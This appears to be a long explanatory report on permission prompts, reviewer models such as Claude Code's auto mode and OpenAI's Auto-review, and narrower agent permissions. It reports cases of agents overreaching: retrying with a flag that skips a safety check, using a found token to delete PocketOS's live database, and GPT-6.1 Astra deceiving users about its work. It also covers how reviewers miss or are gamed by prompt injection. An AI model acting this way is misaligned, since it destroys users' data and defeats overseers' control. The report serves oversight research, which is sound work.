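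On average, the user approves their first harmful action after four weeks. Because the timing is random, half of all such users would approve one within 19 days. Over a year, each would approve about 13 harmful actions and stop one or two.

Slightly more care barely lengthens the average wait. If users catch 13.6% of harmful prompts, as Anthropic's testers did, it grows from 28 days to 29. A user who reads every second prompt would wait 50 days on average. To wait a year, the user would have to stop about 14 of every 15 harmful prompts, a far higher rate than any in these experiments.

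People do not choose at random which prompts to read, although the calculation assumes they do. In the survey by Salerno and colleagues, 76.6% said they look more closely at requests to write or delete something or to gain extra privileges. If these include most of the harmful requests, a user who reads one prompt in ten could catch many more than one in ten of the harmful ones. Most attempts to improve prompts rely on this reasoning.

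### Fewer prompts

Showing fewer prompts, the most obvious remedy, helps only if users use the time they save to read the remaining ones. Suppose a filter removes 36 of the 40 daily prompts, all of them harmless. The user still gets 0.04 harmful prompts a day, now among four. If she reads half of the four, she will approve a harmful one every 50 days on average. If she still reads only one in ten, she will approve one every 28 days, as she did before the filter.

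Yan's experiment gives some reason to doubt that they do. In a second group, a model approved eight routine actions and left ten to the participant, including all seven cases of overreach. Participants in a third group first chose "allow", "ask" or "never" as a standing rule for each of four kinds of action: spending money, sending or publishing information, deleting something and accessing private information.

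| Who decides | Prompts per person | Overreach blocked | Overreach approved when the user was asked |
|---|---|---|---|
| The user, for every action | 18.0 | 59.6% | 40.3% |
| A model for routine actions, the user for the rest | 10.0 | 53.9% | 46.1% |
| The user's standing rules, with prompts where a rule says "ask" | 10.9 | 39.6% | 66.8% |

People who saw 10 prompts blocked no more overreach than people who saw 18. The group with standing rules did worst. They chose "ask" for 114 of their 140 rules, which put off most decisions, and then approved two-thirds of the overreach they were asked about. The difference between this group and the one that approved every action is statistically reliable, but its difference from the group with the model is not. Yan also added people to the rules group after the initial random assignment, which weakens the comparison somewhat.

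It is unclear why rules would make people more permissive. This may be partly because cautious participants chose "never" for some kinds of action and so didn't see prompts about them, which meant that trusting participants answered a larger share of the prompts. That cannot explain the whole result, because the total for blocked overreach includes everything the "never" rules stopped. Perhaps people who have written a rule assume that it has already dealt with the danger. Participants in all three groups felt about equally in control.

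Reducing prompts can also conflict with least privilege. Parkinson, Wang and Mustafa (2026) point out in *Towards Elastic Least Privilege for Agent Planning* that an agent with narrow permissions has to request more as its work changes, and that users are likely to grant broad requests to get on with the task. A company that narrows an agent's permissions without changing how the agent asks for more may therefore tire its users and still give the agent broad access.

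### Prompts only for irreversible actions

A developer could instead show prompts only for actions that can't be undone. Programmers already seem to treat these differently. In the survey by Salerno and colleagues, 69.2% said they were less likely to approve deleting files than other requests, and 23.4% said they would never approve it.

Ordinary users may be less wary. In Yan's study, 12 of the 34 people who approved every action let the agent permanently delete an old work timesheet, though nobody had asked it to and the prompt was in plain language. Perhaps they didn't care about the timesheet, since a permanent loss is not always an important one. A prompt that treats all deletions alike will soon become routine too.

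Someone also has to decide which actions require permission. Yan had a language model sort tools by their likely consequences, using their makers' descriptions. When Yan simulated a rule that banned one kind of action, the system failed to block 14% of the tools it should have blocked, and blocked 4% that it should have allowed. Yan concludes that the sorting is too unreliable to serve as a security boundary by itself.

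In a survey by Salerno and colleagues, 98.1% of programmers were more comfortable with read-only access, which leaves files unchanged. But an agent that has read a private document can pass on what it says, so a list of irreversible actions would have to include sending even ordinary messages if they contain something private, such as Robb's address.

### Approving a plan

Claude Code's users reject plans far more often than single commands, which suggests that developers might do better to ask users once about a plan for the whole task than to ask about dozens of commands. An agent selling the keyboard, for example, could have proposed to answer questions, accept any offer above $12 and arrange a pickup at Robb's building. Robb could then have struck out the pickup.

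But a plan, like Robb's standing permission, must be made before the facts are known. It also cannot list what an agent will do after an unexpected obstacle, such as a locked account, when the agent is most likely to overreach. The agent could ask for approval again at such points. Salerno and colleagues cite an experiment by Zhou and colleagues in which 48 participants preferred to confirm an agent's work at intermediate stages rather than only at the end. That finding is about what people prefer, and they may still miss errors at each stage.

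People's judgment of a plan also depends on how the agent presents it. In a trial reported in Anthropic's *How AI agents shape experts’ judgment calls* (2026), 50 professional analysts carried out a realistic statistical analysis with Claude Code. For choices with more than one reasonable answer, the researchers randomly selected which answer the agent would favor. The analysts went along with the agent 86% of the time, and because of the randomization, agreement this high can't come from their own views alone. Following the agent was not a mistake in this trial, because the alternatives were reasonable. But if experts follow an agent this often in their own field, their approval of its plan is weak evidence that they would have chosen the same plan without it.

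### Clearer previews

The remaining option is to make each prompt more informative. Browser makers faced a similar problem with security warnings. *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues, 2026), a paper on agents, notes that research found the effect of those warnings depends strongly on their design.

Hossain and colleagues study actions that look harmless because the reason to refuse them lies several steps earlier. In their example, a user asks an agent to send only summary totals to an auditor. A malicious note leads the agent to copy the full invoice data into a file called "report.csv". The agent then asks permission to send the file to the auditor. The recipient is correct and the filename is ordinary, so a user who reads the prompt carefully would still see no reason to refuse.

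The researchers compared four kinds of prompt with 80 volunteers, 20 for each kind. Each volunteer made 12 decisions, half of them about harmful requests. The most elaborate prompt showed the user's original restriction and the combined effect of the agent's steps, for example that the attachment contained raw invoice rows and approval would send it to the auditor. Volunteers could open the recorded steps on which this description was based.

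| What the prompt showed | Harmful requests approved | Harmless requests approved | Median time |
|---|---|---|---|
| A short description of the action | 55.0% | 91.7% | 16.3 seconds |
| The exact details of the action | 43.3% | 90.0% | 23.4 seconds |
| The details, the user's restriction and a full log of earlier steps | 32.5% | 87.5% | 38.6 seconds |
| The same facts, organized around the consequence | 24.2% | 85.8% | 33.2 seconds |

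Most of the improvement came from giving people more facts. Organizing the same facts around their consequence seems to have helped further, but the adjusted reduction of 7.9 percentage points is uncertain, with a 95% interval from a 19.7-point reduction to a 3.8-point increase. When a violation depended on a chain of several steps, volunteers approved 7 of 30 requests with either layout.

Better prompts also take longer to read. At the study's median times, 40 short prompts a day would take about 11 minutes, and 40 that spell out the consequence would take about 22. The volunteers made only a dozen decisions in a session of about 20 minutes, and half the requests were harmful. People who see one harmful request in 1,000 would probably start skimming the longer prompts too, so the 24.2% is best read as a result for fresh, alert readers. A developer could reserve the longer format for the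 few actions that most need it.

The preview also depends on software that can work out the consequence. The researchers made sure that every statement shown to the volunteers was correct. In a separate test without volunteers, their monitoring program detected 107 of 120 violations (89.2%). A user who relied on its previews would have had no warning about the other 13.

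## A second model that approves actions: OpenAI's dots and Claude Code's auto mode

A reviewer model judges a proposed action before the harness carries it out. It takes over a job that people do badly at permission prompts, and its reviews do not get worse after fifty harmless requests. Anthropic introduced one in Claude Code in March 2026 as auto mode, and OpenAI added a similar feature, Auto-review, to Codex in April. By autumn, the design had spread to general-purpose agents. OpenAI put a separate check into dots, and xAI's *Use Grok Bot* describes an agent that runs most actions on its own after an automatic review but asks the user to approve others through an approval card.

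### How auto mode reaches a decision

Take again the programmer who asks Claude Code to correct the delivery dates on a shop's website. Claude Code edits the right file and runs a test. Then it tries to publish the new version to the live site, though the programmer has not mentioned publishing. The publishing tool refuses because a safety check has failed, so Claude Code tries again with an option that skips the check. Going by Anthropic's description, auto mode would handle the session like this:

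1. The harness sorts each action. Reading and searching files need no review, and neither do edits inside the project folder, which the programmer can inspect and reverse later. The corrected dates therefore go straight through. Shell commands, web requests and changes outside the folder go to the reviewer, unless a narrow allow rule covers them.
2. The harness prepares the reviewer's reading matter, which consists of the user's messages and the agent's tool calls. It leaves out the agent's own explanations and everything the tools returned, such as web pages and the contents of files.
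3. The reviewer gives a quick yes or no, under an instruction to block when in doubt. The test passes this filter, but the publishing command does not.
4. The same model reads the same material again and this time reasons in writing. It compares the command with a list of forbidden actions, then with a list of exceptions, then with what the user asked for.
5. If the reviewer allows the command, the harness runs it. If not, the agent receives the reason and an instruction to find a safer way instead of a way around the block. After three blocks in a row, or twenty in one session, the harness stops the agent and turns to the user.

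Here the reviewer should block the command at the fourth step. The standard list has more than twenty rules, including one against skipping safeguards on a shared system. Others cover destroying data or sending it outside, weakening security settings, and running code from unknown sources. Users can add rules and name the outside services they trust. By default, the reviewer trusts only the code repository the user is working in.

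Auto mode treats anything the agent chooses on its own as unauthorized until the user says otherwise. Anthropic gives the example of a user who wrote "cancel my job", meaning a program running on a shared group of computers. The agent searched for the job, picked the one with the most similar name and tried to delete it. Auto mode would block this because the job might have belonged to someone else.

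Since then, Anthropic has added a category of actions that the reviewer should never approve, even at the user's request, including sending code or passwords to an outside destination. A user who wants to do this must leave auto mode or run the command themselves. The harness also gives the reviewer some facts it previously lacked, such as whether the agent would be uploading code to a public location.

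Codex runs actions inside its sandbox without review and sends requests to leave the sandbox to the reviewer. OpenAI calls the review feature "a reviewer swap, not a permission grant", because switching it on does not enlarge the sandbox. The reviewer receives the planned action and recent context. According to OpenAI's account of its own use of Codex, the reviewer can approve low-risk actions, and high-risk ones if the user has authorized them clearly enough.

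### Miss rates from 11% to 81%

In March, Anthropic published the first results for auto mode. It tested both stages of the reviewer, the quick filter and the written reasoning, on three sets of actions.

| Test set | Number of actions | Quick filter alone | Both stages |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real tool calls from Anthropic's staff | 10,000 | 8.5% false alarms | 0.4% false alarms |
| Real cases in which Claude Code overreached | 52 | 6.6% missed | 17% missed |
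| Invented attempts to leak data | 1,000 | 1.8% missed | 5.7% missed |

The second stage removes about 95% of the false alarms but lets through roughly three times as many harmful actions. Anthropic accepted this tradeoff to make the feature usable.

Anthropic calls the 17% "the honest number" because those actions came from real work. It is also the least certain of the three figures. It represents about nine of 52 actions, so the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 9% to 30%. Anthropic collected the cases from sessions in which an employee had refused the action or someone had flagged it later, so the set excludes overreach that nobody noticed.

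In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the reviewer identified the action as dangerous but wrongly concluded that the user had consented to it. In one case, a user wrote "Clean up the PR" (a pull request, or proposed code change), and the reviewer treated this as permission to overwrite the project's shared history. Anthropic tried rewording the reviewer's instructions but found no wording that did more good than harm.

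Auto mode did better in the August experiment with 1,053 paid testers. It blocked 937 of the dangerous commands (89%), far more than the testers did. These commands were clearly dangerous and nobody had asked for them, so the reviewer could not make the mistake of misreading a user's consent.

Anthropic also looked at real sessions from May and June that its safety systems had flagged. A model graded the harm in these sessions and found serious harm that the user had not explicitly requested in 6.3% of those with manual approval and 2.4% of those in auto mode. However, users chose the mode themselves and may have chosen manual approval for riskier work.

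Auto mode did far worse in an outside test. besthub.dev's *Can Claude Code’s Auto Mode Replace Human Review?* summarizes an experiment with 128 scenarios that varied several factors, including how many objects a request covered and how much damage a mistake could do. Claude Code took 253 actions, and 142 of them went beyond what the user had authorized. Auto mode blocked only 27 of those 142, a miss rate of 81%. It also blocked 22 of the 111 legitimate actions, or 19.8%.

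Only 160 of the 253 actions were of the kinds that auto mode reviews, and the miss rate among those was 70.3%. These figures imply that 51 of the 115 missed actions never reached the reviewer, because the harness had allowed them as reads, project edits or other supposedly safe steps. The experiment used an older model, Claude Sonnet 4.6. Another Claude model judged which actions were legitimate, and people checked its verdicts.

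A miss rate depends on the harmful actions in the test as much as on the reviewer, so the 11% and 81% figures conflict less than they seem to. A command to send passwords to a stranger is easy to recognize as harmful, but it is much harder to see that a user who asked for one object to be deleted did not mean the three similar ones beside it. Ordinary delegated work includes many cases of the second kind.

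### From Operator to dots

OpenAI's earlier agents relied more on the acting model to ask for approval when needed. Operator, released in January 2025, used a web browser for its user and asked for confirmation before steps such as placing an order or sending an email. OpenAI's *Introducing ChatGPT agent* (2025) describes its successor, released that July, which had its own computer, could plan a meal and buy the ingredients, and prompted users to log in to websites themselves. OpenAI spokesperson Niko Felix told Sherwood News that the company had trained this newer agent to ask permission before tasks with real-world consequences, such as purchases, and to refuse high-risk tasks such as banking.

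If a model trained this way misjudges an action as unimportant, it doesn't ask the user, who never learns that there was something to decide.

Dots, launched on September 29, 2026, work for longer without supervision than those agents did. Each works on a separate cloud computer, and users can link it to over 4,000 apps (Keverenge, 2026, *OpenAI's answer to Meta Muse is a cute AI agent*). OpenAI divides dots' actions into several classes.

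| What the dot is doing | What limits it |
|---|---|
| Background research that nobody requested | It has only read-only tools |
| Acting on what it found | A separate check comes first |
| Anything covered by the user's Custom Rules | The rule can require approval or block the action |
| Buying something | The user must approve |
| Changing a password | The user does it personally |

One of OpenAI's demonstrations shows how these fit together. A dot detects that its user is working through dinner, checks the calendar and suggests two meals for delivery, with prices. The user picks one, and the dot prepares the order but waits for approval before placing it. Users can also watch and redirect a task on a screen called Activity View.

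The read-only limit holds even if the model's judgment is poor, because read-only tools cannot send messages. The dot can still read a malicious page during its research, though. If the page leads it to propose a harmful action later, the separate check has to catch that action.

Custom Rules let users state wishes that a reviewer could not guess. A seller might require approval for any message that contains a home address. Like Robb's "Allow Always", such a rule is a decision made in advance, but a forgotten permission can do much more harm than a forgotten "ask me first" rule, which only adds an extra prompt. Users still have to anticipate the danger, and xAI helps by listing actions that deserve a firm boundary, including sending invitations, publishing, deleting data and accepting legal terms.

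### Checking 400 million actions a day

This example again has 10 million agents taking 40 actions each a day, but assumes that one action in 100,000 is harmful, ten times the earlier rate. It also assumes that a reviewer checks every action, misses 10% of the harmful ones and wrongly flags 0.5% of the harmless ones. These error rates are close to the better published results.

400,000,000 ÷ 100,000 = 4,000 harmful actions a day

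4,000 × 10% = 400 harmful actions missed

399,996,000 × 0.5% ≈ 2,000,000 false alarms

The reviewer stops 3,600 harmful actions a day, a large benefit, but it raises about 556 false alarms for each one. Spread over 10 million users, that is one false alarm per person every five days, which few would find a burden. The same person would get a real alarm about once in seven and a half years. If the harness passed every alarm to the user, it would recreate the permission prompt in its worst form, with hundreds of harmless requests before the first harmful one.

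For this reason, both companies send most blocked actions back to the agent first. Trębacz and colleagues give a snapshot of 10,000 Codex actions inside OpenAI, of which 9,280 stayed within the sandbox. The reviewer examined the other 720, approved 713 and denied 7. After four of the denials Codex found a safer way to continue, and after the other three it stopped and asked the user. Manual approval would have interrupted users 720 times.

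Reviewing only risky actions would reduce the reviewer's workload. If 7.2% of the snapshot's 400 million daily actions needed review, as in Codex, the reviewer would examine 28.8 million. How well this works depends on how accurately the first step identifies risky actions.

| | Review everything | Review 7.2%, with all harmful actions among them | Review 7.2%, with a tenth of harmful actions outside |
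|---|---|---|---|
| Actions reviewed | 400,000,000 | 28,800,000 | 28,800,000 |
| Harmful actions stopped | 3,600 | 3,600 | 3,240 |
| Harmful actions missed | 400 | 400 | 760 |
| False alarms | 2,000,000 | 144,000 | 144,000 |
| False alarms per harmful action stopped | 556 | 40 | 44 |

With perfect sorting, false alarms fall by 93% and no additional harm gets through. If the sorting wrongly treats one harmful action in ten as safe, the number of misses nearly doubles, and improving the reviewer can't prevent these added misses because those actions never reach it. The 51 unreviewed actions in the outside test of auto mode were errors of this kind.

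Two of the assumptions are optimistic. The false alarm rate would probably rise above 0.5% once the easy harmless actions were filtered out. Codex's reviewer denied about 1% of the actions it reviewed, and if all those denials were mistakes, the 144,000 false alarms would become about 280,000. A consumer agent would also need review for more than 7.2% of its actions, since writing to buyers and booking tables can't happen inside a sandbox.

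The 10% miss rate applies to a single attempt. A blocked agent may try a variation, and if each of three attempts independently has a 10% chance of getting past the reviewer, the chance that at least one succeeds is 1 − 0.9³, or about 27%. Auto mode's limit of three consecutive blocks keeps that chance from rising further. OpenAI also halts Codex after repeated denials, partly to discourage it from gaming the reviewer.

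### Objections to reviewer models

It is fair to question how much a second model adds when it is closely related to the model it checks. Auto mode uses one Claude model to supervise another, and OpenAI's *Auto-review* explains that the Codex reviewer is itself a Codex agent with a narrower job. If both models have learned the same error about a command, the reviewer will repeat it.

OpenAI answers that the reviewer's narrower job matters because the reviewer, unlike the agent, is not under pressure to finish the task. This is a good reply for cases where the agent overreaches out of eagerness, but the narrower job does little to catch misunderstandings. When the reviewer took "Clean up the PR" as consent to overwrite shared history, it repeated the agent's mistake. A developer could use a rival's model as the reviewer, but that would show users' private messages to a second company.

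Adding a person does not necessarily help either. In Anthropic's August experiment, auto mode allowed 116 dangerous commands, and the human testers refused only 6 of them. Using those testers as a second check after auto mode would have raised the number of dangerous commands stopped from 937 to 943. More alert people would do better, but the commands the model missed seem to have been hard for people to spot too.

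Text that deceives the agent might also deceive the reviewer, so Anthropic's main protection is to keep that text away from the reviewer. Suppose a file tells the agent to send a list of passwords to a web address "for validation", and the agent obeys. The reviewer never reads the file, but it sees that the user asked for something else and that the command sends passwords to a stranger. A separate program also scans incoming text and warns the agent about anything that looks like an attack.

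This deprives the reviewer of some useful information, so it cannot distinguish a job number the agent looked up from one it made up. But when Anthropic also showed it the agent's explanations and the tools' results, it did worse on the overreach cases, perhaps because the agent's explanations were persuasive. Showing it only the tool calls produced the fewest misses, but it then blocked actions users had plainly asked for.

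Trajectory Labs, a testing company that Anthropic hired, ran 72 prompt injection scenarios ten times each in July 2026. No attack succeeded against three Claude models in auto mode. Only 0.09% succeeded against Anthropic's latest models with no reviewer, so the models' own resistance explains nearly all of that result. The results for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol are better evidence of a reviewer's effect. Attacks succeeded 19.03% of the time when Codex had full access to the computer and 5.83% of the time with Auto-review, a reduction of about 70%, though the sandbox may account for some of it. OpenAI released a new version of Auto-review shortly before Anthropic published these results, so the current rate may differ.

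OpenAI's own tests had looked better, with the reviewer denying 99.3% of invented prompt injection cases. But Trębacz and colleagues also report that testers found ways to mislead it into approving commands, and do not expect reviewers of this type ever to offer firm guarantees. Anthropic's auto mode also missed attacks when it was tested by Apollo Research, a company that tests AI models for dangerous behavior. Apollo inserted artificial attacks into records of real coding sessions, and auto mode missed 12% of them. After Anthropic strengthened the reviewer, it missed 7%, including some it had previously caught.

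The hardest objection to answer is that a reviewer cannot know what the user wants but never said. Anthropic's rule is to treat silence as refusal. This works tolerably in programming, where the user has usually just typed a request. It works less well for dots, because people want them to handle errands they have forgotten. The tester whose dot found an unsent invoice had given no instruction about it. A reviewer would have to be strict and refer almost every such discovery to the user, or be lenient and guess what the user wants.

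Anthropic's rule of treating silence as refusal might have prevented the keyboard sale. Robb had asked for help with buyers' questions but had never agreed to a visit, so a reviewer following that rule should have stopped the message with his address. However, the reviewer would have had to see the message first, and "Allow Always" worked much like the broad allow rules in Claude Code, which let commands run without review. Auto mode suspends those rules while it is on, and Meta could do the same with standing permissions to message strangers.

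### The withdrawal of GPT-6.1 Astra

A reviewer has more to do when the agent it checks is more persistent. One example is GPT-6.1 Astra, which OpenAI held back on September 28. According to OpenAI's Saachi Jain, the model was more likely than its predecessors to deceive and to go beyond its task in pursuit of a goal. TechSpot called the decision a delay, but *Scrapping Astra 6.1 looks like a good call* (Jackson, 2026) describes the October release as scrapped.

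Accounts differ on how often GPT-6.1 Astra misbehaved. Kitson (2026), in *OpenAI cancels launch of GPT-6.1 Astra after critical security issues*, cites Jain's statement to the BBC that the model occasionally misled users about its activities or acted without approval. *OpenAI Unveils Dots, a Paid Work-Focused AI Agent, at Dev Day* (2026), which summarizes the newsletter Platformer, reports that it "regularly" deceived users about what it had and had not done. OpenAI's executives stressed that dots would run on the older GPT-6 Astra, which the company considers much better aligned, meaning that its behavior more closely matches its developers' intentions.

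OpenAI did not rely on a reviewer to make the newer model safe enough. A reviewer is less effective against a persistent agent, which makes more attempts to get past a block, and a deceptive one, which can give a false account of its work. Anthropic's reviewer ignores the agent's account, but the user of a personal agent often has little other information. Jackson credits OpenAI for its decision but argues that a private company should not be the one to make it.

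Trębacz and colleagues warn against using Auto-review as protection from a model that hides its aims. Such a model could submit a request that looks harmless, or do damage inside the sandbox, where Auto-review does not check actions. They recommend that developers also monitor the model's written reasoning for signs of bad intent. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, reported in December 2026 that frontier models are becoming harder to monitor.

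The companies that sell automatic reviewers advise customers not to rely on them alone. Anthropic still recommends that people personally check high-stakes changes to live systems. xAI tells its users that automatic review should be used in addition to least privilege and explicit approval. For the shop's website, that would mean giving Claude Code no credential for the live site until the programmer is ready to publish.

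## A deleted company database and the research on narrower permissions

On April 24, 2026, a coding agent deleted the live database of PocketOS, a small company whose software runs car rental businesses. The agent used a credential it had found in a file. Nobody had given it a credential for deleting the database or asked it to delete anything.

### The deletion

*An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data*, which PocketOS founder Jer Crane posted on X the next day, gives the fullest account. PocketOS was using Cursor, a programming tool, with Anthropic's model Claude Opus 4.6. The agent was doing a routine task in the staging environment, a separate version of the system where programmers test changes before customers see them. It ran into a mismatched credential and tried to fix the problem by deleting a volume, a unit of storage that PocketOS rented from the cloud provider Railway.

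To delete the volume, the agent needed a token for Railway's API, which other programs use to send Railway commands. It searched for one and found it in a file unrelated to its task. Crane had created this token to add and remove web addresses for the company's services, and didn't know that it also worked for other commands, including deletion. The agent sent a single request with the token, the command and the volume's ID, and Railway's software deleted the volume without asking for confirmation. According to Crane, this took nine seconds.

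The volume held the live database. Crane writes that Railway kept the volume's backups on the volume itself, so they were deleted too, and the newest copy he could recover was three months old. The next day, a Saturday, drivers arrived to pick up cars, and the rental businesses had no record of who they were. Crane spent the day helping his customers reconstruct bookings from payment records, calendars and confirmation emails.

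The data still existed. Leib (2026) reports in *'Rogue' AI agent went haywire at tech company* that Railway restored it within 30 minutes once its chief executive, Jake Cooper, was in touch with Crane. By then, more than 30 hours had passed. Railway told Chandler (2026) that much of the delay occurred because a support engineer thought someone was already working on the request (*AI Agent Reportedly Deletes Company's Entire Database, Admits to Violating Guardrails*). Tom's Hardware's *Victim of AI agent that deleted company's entire database gets their data* reproduces the message in which Crane announced the recovery and said he had always loved Railway's tools.

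### How the founder and the companies explained it

Crane blamed Cursor for advertising safeguards that did not stop the agent, and blamed Railway for deleting data without confirmation, issuing tokens with unlimited permissions and storing backups beside the original data. Cooper told Leib that a "rogue customer AI" with a fully privileged token had used an old part of the API that lacked Railway's usual delay before deletion.

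In *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*, Railway engineer Abdelwahab explains that customers who deleted a volume through Railway's website had 48 hours to undo it, while deletions through the API took effect at once. Railway also kept separate "disaster backups" at another site, but the deletion made backups look unavailable on the customer's screen. Abdelwahab admits that the process for creating a token did not make it obvious which level of access to choose.

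Crane and Railway disagree about whether a narrower token was available. Crane writes that every token is effectively all-powerful. Abdelwahab lists tokens for a whole account, one workspace and one project, and says that a customer can limit a project token to one environment, such as staging. Crane's token covered the whole account. A token for staging alone would have prevented the deletion, but it could not have been used to change the web addresses of live services. Crane's complaint is still right in one respect, because none of the three types, as Abdelwahab describes them, is limited to a particular operation such as changing addresses. A project token for the live environment might have allowed the same deletion.

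Leib asked Cursor and Anthropic for comment, but the article contains no reply from either. Cursor states in its documentation that terminal commands need the user's approval by default and that its list of pre-approved commands is "not a security guarantee". The agent deleted the volume with a terminal command, so under those defaults someone should have seen a prompt. Crane doesn't mention a prompt or say which settings PocketOS used.

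Cursor has since changed its approach, and by late June its documentation described automatic review as the default, according to Tech Dev Notes' log of documentation changes, *Cursor Docs* (2026). Cursor's *Run Modes* warns that this reviewer is not a security boundary either, and that the agent can try another approach after the reviewer blocks an action. By default, Cursor also lets the agent read files outside the project folder without asking, which makes it easier for an agent to come across a forgotten token.

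Crane asked the agent why it had deleted the database. It replied that it had guessed the deletion would affect only staging, and that it had violated every principle it was given. Crane presents the reply as a confession. But as Live Science's *'I violated every principle I was given'* points out, a model generates such text from patterns in its training data and the conversation so far, and agents can be sycophantic. An upset user who asks for an explanation is likely to get an apology. The guess about staging is plausible, but the record of the agent's commands is much better evidence than its later account of its motives.

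### What the instructions covered and what the token allowed

In its reply, the agent quoted a standing rule that forbade "destructive/irreversible git commands" unless the user explicitly asked for them. Git is a program that tracks versions of code, and deleting a storage volume is not a git command. Most people would understand that a rule against overwriting some code also rules out destroying a company's database, and the agent made the same inference in its reply. But the rule's author evidently had a different accident in mind. The agent also said it had guessed, although another instruction told it never to do so.

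An earlier case gives reason to doubt that a better-worded rule would have helped. *An AI-powered coding tool wiped out a software company's database* (Nolan, 2025) describes how an agent from Replit reportedly deleted a live database during a code freeze, when nobody is supposed to change the software.

The more basic problem was that PocketOS kept its rules in text for the model to read, and Railway's API had no access to that text. When the request arrived, Railway's software checked only the token, which allowed the deletion.

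Chandler reports that another developer, Alexey Grigorev, lost a database in March 2026. He had Claude Code working on computing resources that a new website shared with his course platform, DataTalks.Club. The agent created duplicates by mistake, tried to remove them, and deleted the platform's live database. Amazon's cloud service restored it within 24 hours. Grigorev then added safeguards outside the agent: more backups, daily tests of whether they could be restored, and settings that block deletion.

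### Five levels at which permissions can be narrower

A permission can be more precise than "may use the calendar". In *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents*, Surapani, Kakitapelli and colleagues (2026) review the research and argue that software should decide separately whether to allow each tool call, instead of relying on a broad credential issued at the start. The decision should take into account who delegated the task, the operation, its target, its arguments (the details filled in for that call) and the time.

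Suppose a user tells an agent to "move Thursday's meeting". A developer could narrow its permissions at five levels.

| What is limited | A suitable limit for this task | What the limit would stop |
|---|---|---|
| The tools the agent can see | Search the calendar, check free times, change an event | Sending email or deleting an event |
| The calls it may make now | Read at once, but make only one change, after finding the event | Rearranging the whole week |
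| The arguments of a call | A new start and end time within working hours | Adding a guest or replacing the video link |
| The data it can reach | Thursday's events, and the hours when the guests are free | Reading about last month's medical appointment |
| What a sub-agent inherits | Access to the guests' free hours until it reports back | A helper moving the event by itself |

A sub-agent is an agent that the main agent starts to do part of the work, in this case comparing the guests' calendars. Surapani and colleagues hold that permissions should never grow when one agent passes work to another. If every sub-agent received a full copy of the main agent's credentials, an error by any of them could do as much damage as an error by the main agent.

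Limiting which tools an agent can see achieves little if one of those tools is very general. PocketOS's agent had a terminal, which can send nearly any command to any service. Limiting the operations the agent could perform or the data it could reach would have stopped the deletion, but Railway would have had to enforce the limit because it received the request.

The user in the example may also have two meetings on Thursday. An agent could move the wrong one without breaking any of the five limits, since they all allow it to change the time of a Thursday event. To narrow the data to the correct meeting, somebody has to know which meeting the user means.

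### Predicting what a task will need

Few people would fill in such a table for every errand, so researchers have tried to automate it. *Empirical Evaluation of Task-Based Permission Scoping Architecture for AI Agents* (Noyan, 2026) tests a system that reads a description of the task and predicts the necessary permissions before the agent starts. Noyan used 600 invented requests from six departments of a fictional company, each labeled with which of 15 permissions it required. The system learned from 500 of the requests and was tested on the other 100.

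Noyan gave three points to each of the most dangerous permissions, such as reading a database, two to each in the middle group, and one to each of the safest. An agent with all 15 permissions would have 31 points. Limiting agents to their department's permissions removed 27.9% of those points, leaving about 22. Adding the prediction for each task raised the reduction to 84.4%, leaving about 5. The difference is large because a department needs many permissions over a year, but a single task needs only a few.

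The 84.4% includes permissions that the system should not have removed, so a system that granted nothing would score 100%. In the test, 21% of tasks lost at least one permission they needed. The test had only 100 tasks, so the true rate could plausibly be between 14% and 30%. Claude Haiku 4.5, a larger general-purpose model that received only six examples, withheld a needed permission in 11% of tasks. However, it granted an unnecessary one in 42% of tasks, compared with 23% for Noyan's model at comparable settings.

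Before the experiment, Noyan set a standard for practical use. Fewer than 10% of tasks should lose a needed permission, and at least 90% of the permissions granted should be necessary, averaged over the different types. Neither model met both conditions at any of six settings. At Haiku's most generous setting, 10% of tasks lost a needed permission, but only about 70% of the permissions it granted were necessary.

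Noyan also tried fixed bans on dangerous combinations of permissions. The bans added no measurable benefit while the predictor was working. With the predictor switched off, they reduced three departments' permissions by 11.5% to 13.6% and blocked 6% to 31% of those departments' legitimate tasks.

Since the system chooses permissions before the agent opens any files, a malicious file cannot cause it to grant more later. But the predictor relies on the task description, so an attacker who can influence that description may get extra permissions.

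### Agents that do more than the user asked

Unneeded permissions would matter less if agents didn't use them. In *OVERACT*, Zhang, Wan and colleagues (2026) tested whether agents use more tools than a request requires when no attacker is involved. Their 720 requests covered eight areas of private life, including banking, health and travel, with six tools in each area. For each request, people had identified the smallest set of tools that would answer it. For instance, "Check my balance" requires a single lookup of one account, but an agent might also fetch the transaction history and the user's card details.

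All seven models called more tools than necessary, averaging about 0.7 unnecessary calls per request. The ratio of tools used to tools needed ranged from 1.18 for DeepSeek-v3 to 2.39 for DeepSeek-v4-Pro. DeepSeek-v3 also missed the largest number of necessary tools, so it probably called fewer tools in general and was no better at judging which were relevant.

The wording of the request mattered most. Zhang and colleagues wrote precise, moderate and vague versions of each request. The models made almost no unnecessary tool calls for the precise versions, but used about 2.7 times as many tools as needed for the vague ones. Some of this extra use may be reasonable, since someone who asks a vague question may want a fuller answer. Zhang and colleagues deliberately used a strict, literal standard and acknowledge that users sometimes want more. Still, their human judges rated most of the extra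 calls as unwanted or neutral.

Zhang and colleagues explain the pattern with a simple decision rule. Let *p* be the probability that a tool is necessary. If the agent leaves out a necessary tool, it pays a cost *m*, and if it uses an unnecessary one, it pays a cost *u*. Using the tool is the better choice when

*p* × *m* > (1 − *p*) × *u*, or *p* > *u* / (*u* + *m*)

If leaving something out counts as four times worse than looking at too much, the threshold is 1/(1 + 4), or 20%. The agent would then open the transaction history whenever it estimated the chance that the user needed it at more than 20%. A vague request puts more tools above that threshold. The rule fits the results, but Zhang and colleagues present it only as an interpretation, and the fit doesn't show that models actually calculate this way. If the rule is roughly right, developers could reduce the excess by penalizing unnecessary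 access more heavily in training, but agents would then give more incomplete answers.

Agents also choose tools that are more powerful than they need. Parkinson and colleagues cite a test of 11 agents in 544 scenarios, in which six of the agents chose an over-privileged tool in more than 30% of cases even though a less powerful one would have been enough. For example, an agent that only needs to read a calendar might use a tool that can also delete events. Either tool may give the same result most of the time, but a mistake with the more powerful one can do more damage.

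An agent can catch some of its own unnecessary calls. Zhang and colleagues had models justify every planned call based on the user's request, then removed the calls that lacked a good justification. This reduced unnecessary access to private data by 43%. Most of the reduction came from removing the calls, and asking for justifications alone did little.

### Written instructions compared with outside enforcement

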